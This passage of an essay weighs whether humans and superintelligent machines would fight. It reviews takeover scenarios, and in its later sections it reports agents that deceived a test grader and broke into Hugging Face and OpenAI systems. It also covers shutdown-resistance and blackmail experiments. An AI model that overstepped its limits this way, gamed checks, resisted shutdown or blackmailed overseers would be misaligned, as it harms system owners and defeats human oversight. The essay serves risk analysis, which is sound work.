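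De Garis expects governments to ban advanced artilects after some nasty accident, and the Cosmists to go underground. If they set up a state of their own on Earth, the Terrans could destroy it in a nuclear first strike. So in his scenario, a few hundred Cosmists move to an asteroid, posing as a mining company or a religious order, and start building artilects there. They also develop a weapon to deter attack, perhaps a plague of microscopic robots. Distance protects them, because they would see missiles coming in time to escape to other asteroids. When the Terrans find out, each side threatens to destroy the other, and the war that follows kills billions. De Garis estimates the number of deaths by extending a trend from the Napoleonic wars through the two world wars, which is a poor forecasting method.

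De Garis also considers the outcome Svedic hopes for, in which artilects ignore humans and leave the planet. He finds this plausible, and even says that the Cosmists might escape and their artilects then leave the solar system. But he doesn't think Terran leaders would wait to find out, because they would have at least an even chance of beating the Cosmists and no chance of beating hostile artilects. In a 2008 conference paper with the same title, he adds that the Terrans would have to strike before the artilects existed, and that the Cosmists would know this and prepare.

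This is a serious problem for the separate-habitats argument, because the war could happen even if the machines were peaceful. The Terrans act on what the machines might be able to do later, as in any conflict where one side is growing stronger. A planned departure makes their decision more urgent, since humans can cut the power to machines on Earth but not to a factory on an asteroid.

But it isn't obvious that the Terrans would be right to fight. Suppose a war with the Cosmists kills 2 billion of the world's 8 billion people, and the Terrans win half the time. If they lose, the Cosmists build artilects, which kill everybody left with probability *q*. The expected number of deaths, in billions, is

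2 + 0.5 × 6*q* = 2 + 3*q* with the war, and

8*q* without it.

The war saves lives only if *q* is more than 0.4, and de Garis says the chance may be remote. Someone who also counted the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct might fight at a much lower probability. Others might not, and de Garis's audiences split roughly evenly when he asked whether humanity should build artilects.

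He also argues that an escape would fail because Terran missiles could catch the Cosmists' ship by accelerating harder than human passengers can bear. That reason wouldn't apply to a ship carrying only machines.

One of de Garis's readers objected that artilects might improve too quickly for humans to form two camps and go to war over them. De Garis agreed that such rapid improvement would rule out the war he predicted, but he thought it would take at least fifty years before real progress on artificial brains even began. AI has advanced much faster than that. This makes a long ideological struggle less likely, but it also gives anyone who wants to stop the machines a reason to act at once.

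### Attacks from space

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space has made us less safe. Long-range nuclear missiles already travel through space, and he thinks colonies on other worlds would bring further dangers. For example, whoever can move asteroids can drop them on Earth.

Deudney sets out this danger in Open Forum's *Planet wars*, an article he wrote before NASA's DART spacecraft changed the orbit of the small asteroid Dimorphos by crashing into it in a September 2022 test. He says that essentially the same technology can push an asteroid away from Earth or towards it. He cites a 1964 book by Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox, who proposed keeping a captured asteroid as the ultimate deterrent. An asteroid two to eight kilometres across would strike with the energy of several million megatons of explosive, and the victims might take it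 for a natural disaster. Deudney wants to ban companies and single governments from altering asteroids' orbits, and to give the job to a consortium of leading states, staffed by their armed forces.

A reply in The Space Review argues that asteroids are far worse weapons than nuclear bombs, and Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* also dismisses the threat. The physics mostly supports them. DART changed the speed of Dimorphos, which is about 160 metres across, by less than three millimetres per second. Changing an asteroid's speed around the Sun by that much would take decades to shift it by Earth's radius. A two-kilometre asteroid weighs about 2,000 times as much as Dimorphos, so the same blow would hardly move it. It is also harder to make an asteroid hit Earth than to make one miss.

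These objections apply more to human attackers than to machines. A government that wants to win a war usually also wants to go on living on Earth, so it has little use for a weapon that would ruin the planet. Machines that lived in the asteroid belt might not mind ruining it, and might be willing to push an asteroid for decades.

They would not need anything as large as an asteroid, either. A thousand tons of metal falling from the Moon's distance would reach Earth at about 11 kilometres per second, with an energy of

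½ × 10⁶ kg × (1.1 × 10⁴ m/s)² ≈ 6 × 10¹³ joules,

which is about as much as the Hiroshima bomb released, although the air would absorb some of it. Throwing a load off the Moon takes only about a twenty-second of the energy needed to throw it off Earth, since the Moon's gravity is so much weaker. In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), lunar rebels and their self-aware computer win independence by bombarding Earth with rocks.

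Distance helps the defenders too. A nuclear missile can cross an ocean in half an hour, but a load of metal would normally take days to arrive from the Moon and months from the asteroid belt. Cole and Cox thought that nobody could stop a large asteroid even with several days' warning, but the warning would leave time to retaliate. If the machines still imported chips and precision parts from Earth, an attack would also hit their own suppliers. The danger from space is therefore mainly a long-term one, once the machines no longer need anything from us.

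In *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, the philosopher Phil Torres (2018) argues more broadly that distance leads to war, and concludes that spreading into space could make human annihilation more likely. Colonies would grow apart in body, culture and politics, and no common government could keep the peace between them. A message to the nearest star and its reply would together take more than eight years. Each colony would have reason to fear a sudden attack by another, and so to attack first. Thomas Hobbes described a similar problem among people without a state. According to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), which examines the argument, Torres thinks we should put off colonizing space for as long as possible.

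Milan Ćirković calls this Hobbesian picture largely flawed in his reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He is more worried that people will take such arguments too seriously and never settle space at all. Torres's reasoning does seem weaker for colonies that are light years apart than for those in one solar system. An attacker would have to send a fleet against an enemy it could see only as it was years earlier, and would gain little that it couldn't find closer to home. The reasoning is also weaker in one respect for machines than for people. Human colonies would come to differ whether they wanted to or not, but a program can check every copy of itself for errors and so keep its goals the same for a very long time. This would help keep the peace among the copies, though it wouldn't do much to reassure the humans they had left behind.

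### Machines that come back

Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose forecast Schmidhuber later made grander, also foresaw trouble. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted in Elon University's archive of predictions, he said companies would move some of their robot factories into space, where minerals are plentiful and there are no rules about pollution or safety. They would need to send only a small "seed colony", because the robots could build everything else, including more robots, from asteroids and sunlight. He expected no problems as long as the companies on Earth controlled the factories and people controlled the companies.

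Then one of the companies goes bankrupt and leaves its research division in space with nobody in charge. Moravec calls the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The robots' makers designed them to be competitive and efficient, so they keep evolving until they have turned all the material around them into machines and use all the available sunlight. This makes them a danger to nearby Earth, where humans by then live in pampered retirement.

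Moravec's forecast shows that resources in space could be plentiful only temporarily. If a 100-ton factory and its descendants all copied themselves every year, as NASA's engineers imagined on the Moon, they would outweigh the asteroid belt after about 55 years and Earth 11 years later. Real factories would run short of energy or some rare element long before that, but the shortages would send them looking for new supplies. Hal Finney, a programmer who compared Moravec's forecast with another in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997), noted that Moravec expected AIs in space to leave Earth alone only for a time.

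Moravec offered a remedy in his book *Robot* (1999). The robots that served people on Earth would have obedience to human laws built into their motives, and anybody who wanted to become much more than human would have to leave the planet. This might keep order on Earth, but it would send the most ambitious minds to join the robots living in space. People would then depend on law-abiding robots to protect them from robots that could improve themselves without legal limits.

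A simpler precaution would be to design space factories to stop copying themselves unless they regularly receive a new code from Earth. An abandoned factory would then die out instead of multiplying out of control. This should work for machines that only dig and weld. But a superintelligent factory would have the same reason to remove the code requirement as to disable any other off-switch, and nobody would be there to see it do so.

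### Humans as a source of rivals

People who stayed on Earth could also be a threat to the machines that left. As Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?*, humans alone might be no match for the first superintelligence, but they could build another that might match it. He therefore expects the first to remove the danger early instead of monitoring us. mkualquiera had a similar worry about a machine that had already left.

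One reply in the comments on Soares's post is that policing humans would cost a powerful AI almost nothing. It could assign several superintelligent guards to every person without using much more energy than the people themselves. Suppose the guards used ten times as much energy as the people they watched. Eight billion people use about 800 gigawatts of food energy, so the guards would need 8 terawatts, or

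8 × 10¹² / 3.8 × 10²⁶ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁴

of the Sun's output, about a fiftieth of a trillionth. The commenter adds that the guards would be copies of defences the AI society already had everywhere else. The AI might not even need to watch everybody, since it could take over the few factories that make advanced chips and the machines that print them.

The reply seems right about a superintelligence that already controls a large part of the solar system. Soares's argument is more worrying when applied to an AI that has only just escaped human control. It may have a few data centres and few or no robots, while its makers still have their laboratories and may be months away from building a better AI. At that point the AI has the strongest motive to remove its rivals and the fewest resources for guarding them. But it is still weak and an attack might fail, so it might prefer to sabotage a few laboratories.

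An AI that guards against new rivals has to stay on Earth, or at least leave guards here, and decide what humans may build. Even if this policing took little effort, it would not be the separation described in the separate-habitats argument. People would survive, but under a permanent occupation that some of them would probably fight.

### War between machines

Svedic argues that species fight because they compete for the same resources. By that reasoning, the main threat to machines should be other machines. Two AI systems with different goals would compete for the same chips, sunlight and metal-rich asteroids, and neither could escape the other by moving somewhere only machines can live.

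Christiano thinks a war of this kind is the most likely reason for humans to die after an AI takeover. In the comments on Soares's post, he explains that a society of machines gains almost nothing in the long run by speeding up its growth by a few days, but one side in a war can gain a great deal. Suppose two AIs each double their industry every week. If one stops for a month to keep Earth habitable, its rival grows to nearly 20 times its size. A united machine civilisation would lose only about a quarter of one galaxy by stopping for that month, but an AI at war could lose the war. So it might wreck the climate or seize farmland even if it would much rather spare us.

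Humans could die in such a war even if they stayed out of it. In the Second World War, Japan and the United States fought over Pacific islands because they wanted airfields, and islanders who had no part in the conflict lost their homes and often their lives.

Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources because he thinks one AI would probably gain such a large advantage that any fight would end quickly. He traces his disagreement with Christiano to this. Another commenter expects several AIs to make a deal to divide everything among themselves, forgetting to include humans. A third points to the European colonial powers, which constantly fought one another but still conquered most of the people they met. This suggests that conflict among machines might not protect humans.

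Moravec also thought war among robots would be rare, because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces." This is a good reason for two evenly matched machines to avoid a long war when others could take advantage of it. It doesn't protect a weak machine that a strong one can take over quickly, and it doesn't apply if there are only two machines. AI systems might also be able to prove to one another that they will keep their promises, which would make peace easier.

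So war among machines is far from certain. Christiano thinks only that it is more likely to kill us than a machine that takes our resources out of complete indifference. That seems reasonable, because war could break out even if the machines cared about us a little. But it does require several AIs to remain roughly equal in power after humans have lost control, and a fast enough takeover by one system would rule that out.

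### Čapek's newts

Karel Čapek, whose robots nearly exterminate humanity in *R.U.R.*, imagined a war between species with separate habitats in his novel *War with the Newts* (1936). In a bay near Sumatra, a sea captain finds intelligent newts that live in shallow water, where humans can't. He gives them knives to fight off sharks, and they bring him pearls in return. Businessmen then breed them by the million as underwater labourers, and governments arm them to defend their coasts.

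The newts have no use for dry land and no particular hatred of people. But they can live only in shallow water near the shore, and eventually there are too many of them for the world's coastlines. They start blowing up the land to make new bays. Their leader, the Chief Salamander, announces over the radio that they mean no harm but need more coast. He offers to keep buying steel and explosives from humans, who continue to supply them.

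The novel shows that two species with entirely different habitats can still fight if one can turn the other's habitat into its own. Svedic compares what humans and machines need today. In the novel, the newts' needs hardly change, but their numbers and their ability to reshape the land grow because humans breed them for profit and sell them explosives.

Čapek's newts can't move into the deep ocean, but engineers could design machines for the seabed, the Moon or the asteroid belt, so machines that can leave are less likely to run desperately short of room. Those that can't leave need land with power lines, cables and factories, much as the newts need coastline, and people already live on most of that land. Machines can also multiply faster than any animal, because copying a program takes minutes. On the other hand, the people who build AI have at least some influence over its goals, whereas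 nobody chose what the newts would want.

In the last chapter, Čapek imagines a possible ending in which the newts split into two nations, go to war and wipe each other out with artificial plagues. The surviving humans then come down from the mountains and start again. This ending is happier than Christiano's, but it depends on the newts using weapons that kill only newts. Machines at war would have little use for germs, and the factories and power stations they built to defeat each other could make Earth uninhabitable for everybody else.

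## What history, present AI systems and expert surveys show

Humans have never met a species more intelligent than themselves, so there is no record of how often such meetings end in war. The evidence comes from loose comparisons with animals and human groups, and from AI systems much weaker than those Svedic and Yudkowsky disagree about.

### Wolves among the monkeys

Most species and groups with clashing interests don't wipe each other out, which gives some people hope that we could live alongside a misaligned AGI. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk through herds of gelada monkeys and leave the young alone, though they would be easy prey. Biologists reported in 2015 that the wolves caught rodents in about two thirds of their attempts among the monkeys, but in only a quarter elsewhere. People could probably exterminate bees, but we need them to pollinate crops. Swimmers and jellyfish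 can hurt each other but mostly keep apart, and few people think about plankton at all.

On this view, an AGI would most likely find us useful, avoid us or ignore us. Trying to destroy an opponent does more harm to the attacker the longer it goes on, because desperate people find new ways to hit back. That is one reason rival gangs and companies often divide a market or look for a new one. Greater intelligence supposedly wouldn't change the odds, since an AGI that could easily exterminate us could just as easily avoid us or trade with us.

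That last step is the weakest, because an AGI that left us alone would still give up the land and energy we use, however easy it became to fight or avoid us. Cooperation is limited too, because it would require humans to keep some leverage over the machines, as the geladas do over the wolves. When one of the wolves seized a young gelada, the adults attacked it and kept it from coming back, so a wolf has something to lose by misbehaving.

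Most of the species that the optimists count, like Schmidhuber's ants, also rarely get in our way. Large land animals have fared much worse.

### Base rates

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* is more systematic. He identifies classes of past events that the arrival of superhuman AGI might belong to, and counts how often such events led to extinction or gave the newcomer control of resources. The table gives his weighted averages for the first fifty years, with the lowest and highest estimates in brackets.

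| Compared with | Chance of extinction | Share of resources the newcomer controls |
|---|---|---|
| The arrival of a much more intelligent species | 6.7% (0 to 67%) | 6% (almost 0 to 50%) |
| Other alleged threats to humanity, such as asteroids and germ warfare | 0.005% (0 to 0.056%) | |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% (0.6 to 6.3%) | |
| Governments and corporations | | 20% (4.7 to 50%) |

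Depending on how he combines the classes, the estimated chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages from 0.03 to 4 per cent. The estimated share of today's human resources that AGI would control ranges from 5 to 60 per cent, with averages from 16 to 26 per cent. The comparisons therefore suggest that machines are more likely to end up controlling much of the world than to kill everyone.

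Freitas-Groff's ranges are wide because they depend heavily on what he counts. About half of all large animal species died out after humans reached their part of the world. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and as far as he knows, the other seven have never driven anything to extinction. Averaged over all great apes, the rate falls to 6.25 per cent, and over all primates, to about 0.1 per cent. A machine that could outdo us at nearly everything seems more like humans than like the average ape or primate. He leans slightly towards thinking that his estimates from species are too low, although he notes that we can design AI, a chance gorillas never had with us.

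The figure for inventions is shakier still. No invention has caused human extinction, so he needs a statistical rule for estimating the rate of something that has never happened. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the rule he uses gives

0.5 / (*n* + 1).

This is 6.25 per cent with 7 inventions and 0.6 per cent with 81, which is roughly his whole range. The answer therefore depends mostly on how finely one divides the history of technology. He calls the exercise rough and wants people to treat the numbers as a starting point.

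Rates of conflict between human groups also vary widely. James Fearon and David Laitin estimated in 1996 that only about 5 in 10,000 pairs of neighbouring ethnic groups in Africa fought in any given year, which would give a pair about a 2.5 per cent chance of fighting in fifty years. The political scientist Graham Allison found 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Critics say he picked rivalries that were already dangerous. But if AI systems gain power quickly, relations with them may resemble Allison's cases more than relations between villages that have traded for centuries.

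Only the rates for human groups are evidence about war, since mammoths couldn't bargain with the people who hunted them. Governments control a large share of what their citizens produce without having to fight them for it every year.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was a running copy of a model with its own task and virtual computer. OpenAI, which ran the agents, gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an independent account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, and Ryan Greenblatt wrote the forecast of deaths from a takeover.

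OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents problems from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and meant to keep the agents cut off from the internet and from one another. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the problems were impossible to solve by the intended route, but the agents rarely gave up.

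OpenAI missed several earlier warning signs or failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In May, during training, an agent that lacked a file left a note asking other agents for it, and others began leaving notes too. By the end of that month, some agents had reached the internet, and a team at OpenAI had noticed. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which also wiped the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July.

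On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its problem was impossible posted a request for help where other agents could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the same place as a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the problems, and could have got full marks by submitting them. But they had read the paper that describes the test and wrongly concluded that OpenAI's grader would also check how they had found each flag, so they spent days trying to deceive it.

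Some of them thought Hugging Face might hold clues about the grader. On 10 July, one agent found working login details for Hugging Face accounts and shared them. The next morning the same agent got the company's servers to reveal private data, and by the afternoon agents were running their own programs there. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined in. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and copied four private collections of code, according to OpenAI.

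Early on 12 July, a large group of agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Other agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems and got full control of a research cluster on 19 July, the day OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues looked at the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted information about the grader or access to it. Eighty-nine wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 had a broader interest in getting computers or passwords, and 21 mentioned helping the other agents. An AI system assigned these labels, and the investigators did not have time to check them closely.

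None of this looks like hostility, and the agents had nothing to gain from damaging Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". One agent that could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines decided not to on ethical grounds, though it kept using stolen passwords. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulative.

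Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or possibly unethical, but almost all of them took part anyway. One explained, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found three to six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, and none that did. This counts against Thorstad's hope that scruples will be enough to hold AI systems back. His chatbot only had to refuse in an imaginary case, whereas these agents took part in the attack after correctly describing the rule against it.

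The case that the agents acted collectively is much stronger. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. The agents set up mailboxes, gave one another the right to veto risky steps, and started signing messages cryptographically after one of them accidentally impersonated another. Some ruined their own chances of passing in order to gather information for the rest. Within a few days, the agents had taken the first steps on Goldstein's path to a machine government, although they owned nothing and had no plan to rule anyone.

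The agents coordinated poorly, however. They overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal. OpenAI also found that they didn't consistently distrust goals that came from other agents. That made them easy to recruit, but presumably an enemy could also mislead them easily.

The agents' behaviour was more like very determined cheating in an exam, on an enormous scale, than a rebellion. They were trying to pass OpenAI's test, so in a sense they still accepted its authority. But they also acted together, broke their instructions and took over part of their owner's computer systems, which is uncomfortably close to an organised attack on the people in charge. If cheating can lead to this much damage, whether the machines meant to rebel may not matter much to the people whose servers they break into.

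The agents did not seek territory either. They sought passwords, computing power and internet access, which they found in networks that people were using at the same time. This doesn't refute the claim that machines could one day live elsewhere, since these agents had no way to leave. But it does support instrumental convergence, because agents with hundreds of different problems to solve ended up seeking the same things. Any conflict was over information that a data centre in orbit would not have contained.

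The independent investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. They could not rule out that it had misled them. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is the most important question for judging the risk of war.

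### Other incidents

The attack on Hugging Face was the largest known case. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic's agents have also hacked into other companies' systems. The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of a cyber test.

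These numbers are a poor guide to how often AI systems misbehave in ordinary use, because many of the incidents happened in tests that asked the system to hack something. We also can't infer the agents' goals from a count of forbidden actions, most of which can be explained simply by the agents trying to finish the job. The collective behavior may be more general, though, since Wijk and colleagues mention reports that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards.

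### Experiments on shutdown and replacement

Researchers have already tested whether today's models accept the off-switch that Goldstein expects humans and machines to fight about, with mixed results.

In 2025 the research group Palisade gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had not been told to allow it, and in 7 of 100 when it had. In a larger Palisade study later that year, some models interfered up to 97 per cent of the time in some versions of the test.

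This is disturbing, but the models may not have been protecting themselves. They had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and couldn't do both. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test with an added sentence saying that the shutdown took priority, the models they tried stopped resisting. Palisade found that clearer instructions often reduced resistance, though not in every model, and that models resisted more when told they would never run again. The most likely explanation is that the models were confused by the instructions and had a strong habit of finishing tasks, and perhaps also imitated how people write about death.

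Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at an imaginary firm. In one version, the model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. Telling the models not to harm people or reveal private information made this much less frequent but did not eliminate it.

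The obvious criticism is that the researchers contrived the story to encourage blackmail. As they admitted, they put the threat and the means of blackmail in the same small set of emails and left few other ways to avert the threat. The models may also have detected that the story was contrived. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test. The model may behave better when it detects a test, or it may write that a situation is real when it is already role-playing.

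In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticized research on scheming AI more broadly. They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, when researchers relied on striking anecdotes and were too quick to see human intentions in the animals' behavior. They called for proper control conditions and clearer theories. Their criticism is fair, and it applies more to the blackmail figures than to the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had scripted.

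Some of the agents in that attack also agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, often after concluding that they could no longer pass. One reasoned that its prospects were already close to zero, so the sacrifice was rational. This doesn't fit a simple drive to survive, but it is what one would expect if staying switched on is only a means to an end. It suggests that Zador and LeCun are right that these systems have no animal instinct for survival. It also suggests that this is less comforting than they think, because a system that doesn't fear its own end is harder to deter.

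In both kinds of shutdown experiment, each model acted alone, against its instructions or its employer. None tried to organise other systems or secure a place of its own.

### What robots can do

To fight on the ground, an AI would need robot bodies, and these have improved quickly in some ways. In April 2025, the fastest humanoid robot in a Beijing half-marathon took two hours and 40 minutes and needed several battery changes. A year later, the winner took just over 50 minutes, faster than any human has run the distance, although people steered many of the other robots by remote control. Schmidhuber's view that walking robots have improved little looks too pessimistic, at least for running on roads.

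His claim about repairs is better supported. A humanoid made by the Chinese company UBTech can change its own battery in about three minutes, which is useful in a factory but far simpler than replacing a worn-out motor. In 2025 engineers at Columbia University showed simple robots, made of bars with magnetic ends, that could pick up more bars and add them to their own bodies, but people had made all the bars. No robot army could keep itself in working order for a month, let alone the years a war might last.

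Armed robots are already common in wars between humans. Ukraine's factories made well over a million drones in 2024, and in 2025 one of its brigades said it had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. Soldiers controlled those machines remotely. Some drones can steer themselves through the last few hundred metres to a target an operator has picked, which helps when the enemy jams the radio link. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used weapons programmed to attack without a link to an operator, but the report did not establish that such a weapon had chosen and killed anyone by itself.

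Governments and armed groups command all these machines. American policy requires weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. The robots of 2026 could not fight humanity as an independent army, because they would need people to build, arm and charge them and drive them to the front.

An AI system might instead take over weapons that people maintain, or persuade some people to fight for it. Palisade let a language model control a robot dog with a large red shutdown button, and the model interfered with the button in 3 of 10 runs with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. The dog was unarmed and its task was to patrol a room, but the same interference would be much more serious in a machine with a gun.

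### What expert surveys measure

In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent. It was 10 per cent when the question specified humans' inability to control advanced AI as the cause, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. Different people answered the two versions, but the gap still suggests that many of the answers were rough guesses. Only about 15 per cent of the people invited took part.

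The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament brought together AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12 and 2.1 per cent. The institute later had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend weeks debating the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' median stayed at about 0.1 per cent.

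These surveys were all taken before the incidents of 2026, and the superforecasters in particular underestimated how fast AI would improve. But even a perfect estimate of the chance of extinction would not give us the chance of war. Two experts could both put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent for different reasons. One may think that war is impossible, but that there is a 5 per cent chance of machines taking over without a fight and then destroying our habitat. The other may think there is a 50 per cent chance of war, and a one in ten chance that such a war would wipe out humanity.

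It would also leave out most wars. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent of the people then alive, so a war with machines on that scale would not count as extinction or as a catastrophe in the institute's tournament. Some of the deaths the experts have in mind may come from terrorists who use AI to design a virus, rather than from a fight between humans and machines.

Opinion polls have the same problem. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 61 per cent of Americans agreed that AI could threaten civilisation. But when the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans that year to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, 4 per cent chose AI and 42 per cent chose nuclear war. Someone who fears robot soldiers and someone who fears that a faulty program will launch nuclear missiles could both have agreed with the Reuters/Ipsos statement.
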